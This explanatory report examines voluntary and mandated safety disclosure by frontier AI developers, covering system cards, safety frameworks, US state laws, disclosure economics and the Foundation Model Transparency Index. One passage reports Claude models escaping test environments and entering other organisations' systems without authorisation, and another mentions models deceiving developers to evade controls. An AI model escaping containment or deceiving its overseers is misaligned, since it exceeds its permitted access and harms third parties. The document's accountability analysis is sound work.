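# Criteria for judging voluntary safety reporting by frontier AI developers

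## What developers publish about safety, and which parts are voluntary

Safety reporting is voluntary when AI developers publish information about the dangers of their models without a legal duty to do so, or under a duty that leaves most of the content to them. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They report how they tested a model, what harmful tasks it could help with (such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network), what safeguards they added and why they judged it fit for release. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but unless the company invites them in, they depend on its own account of its internal tests, its unreleased models and the discussion that led to a release.

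### The documents

The best known of these documents is the system card, which a developer publishes about a particular model (some developers call it a "model card"). It normally contains test results, including tests for dangerous abilities, along with known faults, the safeguards in place and sometimes an outside tester's findings. Some run to more than a hundred pages. Business customers use system cards to decide whether to build on the model, researchers use them to check or repeat tests, and journalists and officials use them to judge whether the release was reasonable. Developers usually publish the card on release day, which is too late for outsiders to influence the decision to release the model.

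A safety framework comes earlier. It is a standing policy that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It centers on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" one, which requires them during development. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to give people with only a basic technical background significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both examples come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve published frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. All twelve described deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions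 for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven addressed elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test. This is a serious gap, because poor elicitation can make a model appear to be below a threshold it has crossed.

In a risk report, a developer uses stated evidence to argue how large the risk from its models is. The report has to reach a conclusion and defend it, whereas a system card can list results and leave readers to interpret them. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. The natural readers are outside evaluators, academics, regulators, and the company's own board, who are able to challenge the argument. The board also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

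The release policy is the set of rules a developer uses to decide whether, when and to whom to release a model. Developers seldom publish it separately. Parts of it appear in the safety framework, as conditions for halting a deployment, and other parts in the system card, as reasons for releasing a model to everyone or only to selected customers. Readers often need both documents to work out what would have stopped a release.

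A useful incident report gives the date of a failure, the sequence of events, the cause and what the company changed afterwards, so that other developers can look for the same fault in their own systems and officials can decide whether to step in. Several incident reports appeared in 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents.

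### Where they came from

The model card is the oldest of these forms. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model, stating what the model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. They were concerned about uneven performance, such as an image classifier that makes more mistakes with some faces than with others. Developers added dangerous abilities to the cards later, as language models improved.

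In 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Among other things, the companies promised to test models before release, with outside experts taking part, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. METR had proposed safety frameworks, and the first company published one in September 2023.

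Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. By December 2025, METR had found twelve companies with a published framework.

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later White House statements) signed the most recent pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. According to Mascellino, the accord has four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator,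 and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

Under dates set later, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A more basic limit for outsiders is the lack of required public reporting. The 2023 and Seoul pledges were in part promises to publish, but in press accounts of the accord, the reports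 go to the board and none of the four layers requires a company to make its auditor's findings public.

A voluntary federal framework of August 2026 lets companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). In October the administration's AI task force assigned one of its vice chairs to build a system through which developers would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

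### What the law requires in December 2026

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). But the binding rules on safety reporting come from American states and the European Union. Of the state laws, only California's is in force so far.

That law, Senate Bill 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties and the risks of using its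 own models internally. The risks in question are all "catastrophic", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must come from a model assisting with weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Some of its contents are clerical (release date, supported languages, a way to contact the company). Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains these items satisfies the law. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practice in these disclosures.

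California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish what the law requires, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. For the smallest company classed as a large developer, the maximum fine per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of an earlier bill the governor had vetoed.

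New York and Illinois copied the template with changes. The law firm Davis Polk describes the final version of New York's RAISE Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares all three laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
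| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois audit is the largest departure. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the engrossed version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), the auditor sees the unredacted documents and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act and what *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls "their own standards",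 but not whether those standards are good.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the authorities. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, but those that do not sign it must still meet the Act's requirements another way. The Code is more specific than the American laws in places. For instance, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. But the full report on a model goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

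### What stays with the developer

These laws leave many decisions to developers. California does not specify where a capability threshold lies, which tests a developer must run, how hard it must try to elicit a dangerous ability, whether outside evaluators take part, or how long a summary must be. The required risk assessments do not cover harms that are less than catastrophic, such as political bias and emotional dependence on chatbots. The developer may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow.

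Another gap is models that a company keeps for its own use. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party. For internal use, large developers send the state a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, normally every three months, and the state keeps it confidential.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers events that cause death or injury, catastrophic risks that materialise, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It seems to exclude a case where a model under test breaks into another firm's server and injures nobody, unless that kind of deception was involved. Developers report covered incidents to the state, and these reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public is due to receive an anonymised annual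 digest starting in January 2027. Public accounts like those of 2026 therefore still depend largely on whether companies choose to give them.

### Three senses of "voluntary"

People call all of this reporting voluntary, but the word covers three different situations.

Some reporting is entirely voluntary. Developers have no duty to publish their tests for political bias, for example, or to tell the public when a model escapes a test environment without hurting anyone. A developer that reports these things one year can stop the next without breaking a law or a promise. Its silence may mean that nothing happened or that it chose not to disclose what did.

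In other cases the developer has signed a pledge that carries no penalty and that no court will enforce, such as the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments or the 2026 accord. A pledge gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, and breaking it may damage the company's reputation or lead to stricter laws (the accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations"). Companies have since weakened some of their promises.

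Finally, some legal duties let the company decide what it must do. A large developer in California must have a safety framework and can be fined for breaking it, but the developer writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this design. It argues that companies hold much of the expertise, so they should be trusted to devise their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. However, the risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones.

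A single system card can contain all three kinds of disclosure without labeling which is which. It may summarize catastrophic-risk assessments because California requires it, describe outside testing because the company signed a pledge, and devote forty pages to the model's behavior in long conversations because someone on the staff thought it mattered.

Compliance also doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Suppose one company writes that it assessed its new model under its framework, found it below every threshold and used no outside evaluators. Another publishes the tests, the scores, the failures, an outside reviewer's objections and its reasons for releasing the model anyway. Both may have met the legal requirement. The second report is longer and looks better, but a company can easily fill two hundred pages and still omit the result that would have worried readers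 most. Outsiders therefore need other ways to tell a good report from a poor one.

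## When a voluntary statement tells outsiders anything

A voluntary statement carries information only if the company would have been less likely to make it had the facts been worse. Economists developed this principle by studying what sellers disclose, usually when they know more about a product than buyers do. How much outsiders learn from a developer's claim that its model is safe therefore depends on how likely a developer with a dangerous model would be to make the same claim.

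### Bayes' rule applied to a disclosure

Outsiders can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to calculate how much a voluntary statement should change their estimate of risk. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new model is risky, and that developers publish a detailed result from their weapons tests 90% of the time if the model is safe and 30% of the time if it is risky. Out of 100 developers, 80 have safe models and 72 of those publish, while 20 have risky models and 6 of those publish. So 6 of the 78 that publish have risky models, and publication lowers the estimated risk to about 8%. Of the 22 that stay silent, 14 have risky models, so silence raises the estimate to about 64%.

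The calculation is shorter in odds:

odds of "risky" afterwards = odds before × (chance of the statement if risky ÷ chance of the statement if safe)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The odds start at 1 to 4. Publication has a likelihood ratio of 30/90, or one third, which changes the odds to 1 to 12. Silence has a ratio of 70/10, or seven, which changes the starting odds to 7 to 4. Silence moves the estimate so far because safe developers in this example are rarely silent. If safe developers published only half the time, silence would raise the risk from 20% to only 26%. Readers can therefore count a missing result against a company only where most companies with good results publish them.

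A sentence that safe and risky developers would use equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate at 20%. "We take safety seriously" is probably one of these. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal "neutral" because it doesn't change any reader's beliefs, whatever they were beforehand. A developer can therefore add many pages of neutral sentences to a system card without giving readers a reason to revise their estimate.

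Readers cannot look up the 90% and the 30%, so they have to work them out from what each kind of developer stands to gain or lose by publishing. The economic models are meant to do this.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when anyone can make it freely and nobody can check it. If readers rate a developer higher for writing "very safe" than for writing "fairly safe", developers that would have written "fairly safe" will switch to get the higher rating, and the phrase will no longer distinguish one developer from another. Kevin Smith of Stanford uses this argument in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9* to prove that a sender who always wants a higher rating can never get one by talk alone.

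*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that talk can still convey information when the two sides' interests partly overlap. The sender then reveals only which range the truth falls in, and can convey more as those interests move closer together.

In one example, safety scores run from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A developer wants a rating 10 points above its true score but no higher, perhaps because customers who trusted the model too much would later blame the company. It can convey at most whether its score is above or below 30. Readers estimate the score at about 15 if they get the lower message and about 65 if they get the higher one. A developer at exactly 30 would like a rating of 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no reason to prefer one message to the other. If the developer wants a rating 25 points or more above its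 true score, readers learn nothing from its message.

The favourable message in this example covers 70 points of the scale and the unfavourable one only 30, so the favourable message is vaguer. Smith's example is a manager who reports that a project "is going well". A developer that describes its safeguards as "robust" is making a similarly vague claim.

### Unravelling

Outsiders are much better off if a company can withhold the truth but cannot lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this as the other main branch of the theory and traces it to two 1981 papers, one by Milgrom and one by Grossman. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller gives no number, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with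 three apples could truthfully have written "at least three". By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, and the seller, knowing this, discloses everything.

If developers' safety scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and none of them published, readers would assume that each scored 50, the average. Every developer above 50 would then gain by publishing. Those still silent would average 25, so developers between 25 and 50 would publish too. That would lower the average among the silent to 12.5, and so on until only the very worst had nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom proves a similar result for a salesman with many pieces of data, and describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

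Some people argued that the law should force sellers to disclose facts that would cost them almost nothing to reveal. Grossman's model implies that a law against lying would be enough, because sellers would then disclose those facts out of self-interest. If the same were true of frontier AI, voluntary reporting would require very little legislation.

But the result depends on three assumptions:

- Readers can verify what the company states.
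- Disclosure costs the company nothing.
- Readers know that the company has the information.

### Where unravelling stops

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. A company might have to pay someone to verify its figures, or it might give something away to competitors. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives the score T below which companies stay silent when disclosure has a fixed cost c:

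T − c = the average score of everyone below T

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing loses a developer 20 points, this becomes T − 20 = T/2, so T is 40. Developers below 40 stay silent, and readers correctly rate them at 20, the group's average. A developer that scores 45 publishes because it keeps 25 points, more than the 20 it would get by staying silent. One that scores 35 would keep only 15, so it stays silent. Readers cannot tell a silent developer at 38 from one at 2, and with dangerous technology that may be the difference they most need to know.

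The higher the cost of disclosing, the more developers stay silent. By the same formula, only developers below 4 stay silent when the cost is 2 points, but all of them do when it is 50. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) makes the more general point that a cost stops unravelling only if it is large enough that some company would do worse by disclosing than by letting readers assume the worst. So a developer that cites the cost of publishing as its reason for silence also has to show that this cost is large compared with the harm from what readers would otherwise conclude.

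Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold facts whose release would not hurt the business. One explanation is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information to release. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer never ran a test, and that it cannot prove this. On the same scale, developers that did run the test now stay silent if they scored below about 31. Out of 100 developers, 20 have no result and about 25 are withholding a low score. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they give both the same rating. The untested developers would score 50 on average, which raises that rating above what the low scorers would get by disclosing. The cut-off rises to about 41 if the chance of having no result is 50%, and falls to about 18 if it is 5%.

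This kind of silence is fairly easy to remedy. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, found that companies disclose worse results as investors become more likely to know whether the company has information. A developer that lists the tests it ran gives up the excuse that there may have been nothing to report.

Milgrom pointed out another weakness in his model, which is that it assumes the buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know". He also worked through a version in which the buyer can take in only a few items, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer can allow for this only if he knows how many items there were. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, with each score equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and publishes the best three. Those three will average about 82. If it had run only three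 tests and published them all, they would average 50. Both system cards would list three tests, so readers couldn't tell that the higher scores came from selective reporting.

### Are readers sceptical enough?

All of these models also assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game where a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. The experimenters also asked both players what they believed, to separate mistaken beliefs from careless choices. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing, unless they had repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly predicted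 how much senders withheld.

Developers with low scores can benefit from silence even if only some readers are too trusting. In the earlier case where disclosure is free and readers can verify it, if half of them assume that silent developers score 50 on average and the other half judge silence correctly, every developer below 33 does better by staying silent. Procurement officers and regulators may be warier than laboratory players, but people who read system cards get little of the feedback that seems to matter, since they seldom find out what a company left out.

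Smith notes that company managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, and suggests that they do so because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they delay. AI developers have also disclosed bad news, including the testing incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reported in 2026. A company that expects to publish many reports has more to lose from an exposed omission than Grossman's seller, who meets each buyer only once.

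### Which assumptions hold for AI developers

Outsiders can verify some of what developers publish, for example by rerunning a public test on a released model and comparing the scores. They usually cannot do this with an unreleased model or a version with its safeguards switched off, and they cannot see how thorough the company's elicitation was. California's fines for false statements may deter some lying, but only about catastrophic risk. Much of a system card therefore falls between verifiable disclosure and cheap talk.

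Disclosure is not free either, because a detailed result can help competitors and attackers.

Whether readers know that a company has the information depends on the subject. A developer knows how much computing power it used and which outside evaluators it hired, so its silence about those cannot be due to ignorance. It also knows the results of any test that its safety framework commits it to run, unless it broke the commitment. But when a company says nothing about a harm that its framework leaves out, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, readers cannot tell whether it found a problem or never looked. Dye's model applies almost exactly to this case.

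Frontier AI complicates Grossman and Milgrom's assumption that everyone agrees on which results are good. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can act, for instance by patching vulnerable software, but a rival may also infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories lose most when a rival speeds up, so whenever a warning might provoke one, they withhold warnings more often than others. Silence in Ding's model can therefore mean either that a laboratory found nothing or that it found something and has a lead to protect.

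An alarming disclosure is hard to interpret for the same reason. People normally believe a company that admits something against its own interest, but an admission that a model is dangerous is also a claim that it is powerful, which investors may like. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding acknowledges that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans, so the racing effect remains a prediction. The mixed audience may also make disclosures more informative, as in a model from Smith's notes on cheap talk where a public statement becomes more informative because two audiences react in opposite ways. A developer that exaggerates a danger to impress investors risks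 alarming regulators and customers.

### Properties of an informative report

The assumptions behind unravelling hold only in part, so readers cannot reliably identify the worst developers by their silence. They have to look at the content of what a company publishes, and the models imply five properties that make it informative.

A voluntary statement should be specific, because a claim is informative only to the extent that it rules something out. "The model gives little help with biological weapons" could describe a wide range of results. A report that 12% of novices completed a laboratory protocol with the model's help, against 10% with a search engine, would exclude nearly all of them. A specific report also gives dates and model versions. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) shows that when the thing observed keeps changing and proving an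 observation's age costs money, those with recent observations pay for the proof and those with old ones disclose nothing. A test reported without a date may well describe an earlier version of the model.

A voluntary statement should be checkable. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can confirm, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can confirm because "best" has no clear meaning. To check a test result, other people need the method, the scoring rule and some way to repeat the work. The prospect of a check improves the likelihood ratio if it deters risky developers from publishing reassuring results. If it cut the share of risky developers that publish one from 30% to 10%, publication would lower the estimated risk to under 3%, instead of 8%.

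A voluntary statement should be hard to fake, especially where nobody can check the claim directly. In Grossman's example, a car buyer can't judge how well the manufacturer built the car but can see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdown can replace a description of the workmanship. The warranty works because it costs a maker of bad cars more than a maker of good ones. Similarly, a developer could accept a penalty if a specified failure occurs, or give an outside evaluator the right to contradict it in public. Expense alone doesn't make a statement informative, because a polished two-hundred-page document costs a careless company about as much as a careful one.

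The developer should also commit to the test, and to publishing the outcome, before it knows the result. Suppose safe models pass a noisy test 90% of the time and risky models pass it 30% of the time. If the developer has to publish its first attempt, a pass lowers the estimated probability that the model is risky from 20% to 8%. If it can run the test three times and publish only the best attempt, a risky model will pass at least once about 66% of the time, and a published pass, which could be worded identically, lowers the probability only to 14%.

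A company that commits in advance to reporting a test's result honestly can still choose an easy test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who must choose an investigation in advance and report its result honestly. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that only 30% are guilty. A developer can similarly use weak elicitation, which lets safe models pass along with many dangerous ones. Readers need to know how demanding the test was as well as when the company chose it.

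Finally, the report should list the tests the company ran, the tests it planned but dropped, and the risks it never examined. Without this list, readers can't distinguish a developer that withheld a bad result from one that had no result, or tell whether three good scores were the best of ten. Most developers could fit the list in a page or two, and it would reveal far less to competitors and attackers than the results would.

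## Judging a report by how much it discloses

Outsiders can judge a report by its coverage, using their own list of questions for every developer instead of the topics each company chooses, and counting how many each one answers. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have done this since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as companies well behind the frontier.

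### The case for coverage

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, call transparency "an essential precondition for public accountability, scientific innovation, and effective governance". The case for a long list of disclosures is that outsiders can't tell in advance which facts will matter. The researchers' main precedent is social media, where companies disclosed little about how they moderated content or shared user data, and this secrecy contributed to harms such as the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. A short list written for one group of readers would also leave out much of what others need. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, in its announcement *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), lists businesses, academics, policymakers and consumers among those who lose out when companies disclose less.

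A common list also reveals gaps across a whole industry. In 2023 the best company satisfied only 54 indicators, but 82 were satisfied by at least one company. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that most of the missing disclosures are feasible and unlikely to seriously harm a business, since a competitor already makes them. They also suspect that some companies omit information only because nobody there has considered disclosing it.

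A competitor's disclosure is good evidence that a company could disclose the same information when the two are in similar positions. Anthropic and OpenAI both earned the 2025 point for publishing risk evaluations at release, so Google, which did not, would struggle to argue that publishing them is too burdensome. The evidence is weaker when a small developer reveals how much computing power it used and a frontier developer refuses. Google says that this figure could expose trade secrets and help attackers, and a company with a less advanced model has less to lose.

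The yes-or-no format is meant to limit the grader's discretion. Two researchers score each answer independently, and their scores matched 85.2% of the time in 2023 and 89.4% in 2025 (138 disagreements in 1,300 decisions). Consistency matters because Stanford has partnerships with some of the companies it grades, including Google and IBM, though the researchers say these did not affect the results.

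### How a company gets its score

In the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, sort the indicators into three domains that follow a model from its ingredients to its use:

- 34 "upstream" indicators cover training data, computing power, energy and cost.
- 30 "model" indicators cover the model's design, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release.
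- 36 "downstream" indicators cover who uses the model, the rules for using it, monitoring after release and accountability.

Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. In 2025 the team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven agreed. They had four weeks, or up to six on request, to answer all 100 questions, and they could include facts they had never published, since the team would make the reports public. For another six companies, the team searched official documents with an AI agent's help.

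After the first round of scoring, every company received its draft scores and the reasons for them, and had a week to respond. Many followed up with emails and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points. The final score therefore partly measures how much work a company put into the process. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Some of that gap probably exists because secretive companies are also less willing to write a report.

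The 2025 edition kept only nine of the earlier indicators unchanged. Fifty-five were new, and the team derived the remaining 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many indicators became stricter. A vague description of a model's capabilities used to earn a point, but a company must now list the capabilities it specifically optimized for in the later stages of training. An evaluation counts as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts. A few indicators became easier to meet. Companies need to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and if they lack a figure, they can earn a point by saying so and naming the supplier that has it.

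### Three indicators on risk and release

The "risk thresholds" indicator overlaps with the capability thresholds in safety frameworks. A company satisfies it by disclosing the levels at which it considers a risk unacceptable, moderately high or low enough for normal use. Seven of the 13 companies did so. A company earns the point for disclosing the levels regardless of where it sets them, so a company with a reckless threshold can earn it as easily as a cautious one.

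To earn the "risks evaluation" point, a developer must test the model's risks before release and publish the results at release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned it. IBM reported seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on a benchmark of harms such as explicit content, discrimination, violence and leaks of personal information. None of the benchmark's categories was specifically about weapons or cyberattacks. The scores that Wan and colleagues quote are also labeled Granite 3.0, although the index assessed Granite 3.3. A reader worried about biological weapons would learn very little from IBM's answer, but it earned the same point as the other three.

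Seven companies satisfied the "release stages" indicator, which covers the steps between internal use and general availability. Google said that deployment "may start with testing internally, then releasing to trusted testers externally", before a wider rollout. This is a useful description of Google's usual practice, but it omits which of these steps Google took with Gemini 2.5, the model under assessment, and what would have stopped the release.

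### Results

The average score in 2025 was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The last column of the table adds up the points for the ten indicators on risks and on safeguards built into the model.

| Company | Who prepared the report | Total (out of 100) | Risks and safeguards (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
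| IBM | Company | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | Company | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Company | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Index team | 46 | 7 |
| Google | Company | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | Company | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Company | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Index team | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | Company | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Index team | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | Index team | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Index team | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Index team | 14 | 0 |

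Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, and four published tests of risk. The researchers say this is because capability results help sell the product, whereas risk results could encourage lawsuits. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without this figure, readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

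The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so have reason to ask questions. The largest developers scored much lower. Five of them, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored between 31 and 46. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on frontier AI safety. Microsoft, another member, declined to take part. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. If unravelling worked well here, the most open of the five would gain by disclosing more than the others, which would then have to disclose more too.

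### Comparing one year with another

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40.69. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the last result as an industry-wide decline in transparency. The averages alone are poor evidence for this, because the method changed each time.

In 2023 the researchers scored ten companies using public information they had found themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 companies submitted reports on the same 100 indicators, and on average each made new information public for almost 17 of them. Much of the rise in scores came from these reports. Readers could now see facts that had been private, but the rise doesn't mean that companies had become more open in their ordinary system cards. The 2023 searches probably missed some disclosures too. In 2025 the team's AI agent found relevant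 information that the human researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company.

The index's questions, the companies it covered and the source of the answers all changed in 2025. The four new companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22 points and pulled the mean down. The changes reported for the nine companies covered in both 2024 and 2025 imply that their average fell by only five or six points, compared with 17 for the overall average, and they faced stricter questions in 2025. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted reports, but only 30% did in 2025.

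Individual companies' answers are better evidence of a retreat. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, then stopped naming one. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it used, but no longer said how many. Over the same year, IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, despite the stricter questions. So some large developers became more secretive, but the index doesn't show how much disclosure changed across the industry.

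The latest scores come from the 2025 edition, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. The scores cover older models, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and predate California's law. Wan and colleagues expected scores on training data to rise in 2026 because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use.

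### Objections to the index

A company earns a point for disclosing something, even if what it discloses is bad. Bommasani and colleagues explain that a developer that admits to paying its data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour and doesn't disclose it would not. They warn readers not to treat the index as a measure of responsibility, and they accept that it may encourage companies to publish more without behaving better.

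They reply that disclosure is a first step that lets other people judge the conduct. Another argument for scoring this way is that if graders took points off for bad facts, the companies with the worst facts would have one more reason to hide them. Both arguments work well for wages, because anyone can see that one cent an hour is too little, but less well for safety tests. A reader who learns that a model scored 0.86 for "harmful information" can't tell whether that is good or bad without knowing what the test involved and how hard the company tried to make the model fail.

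Companies can also earn points while disclosing little. In 2023 the graders usually rounded half-points up, and they gave a point to a developer that explicitly said it did not share the information. In 2025 companies often gave a stock explanation for not disclosing information. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 indicators, and Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the answer for 33. The word "proprietary" is slightly informative because it implies that the company has the information. But when a company uses the same sentence 27 times, readers can't tell whether a particular omission protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing fact.

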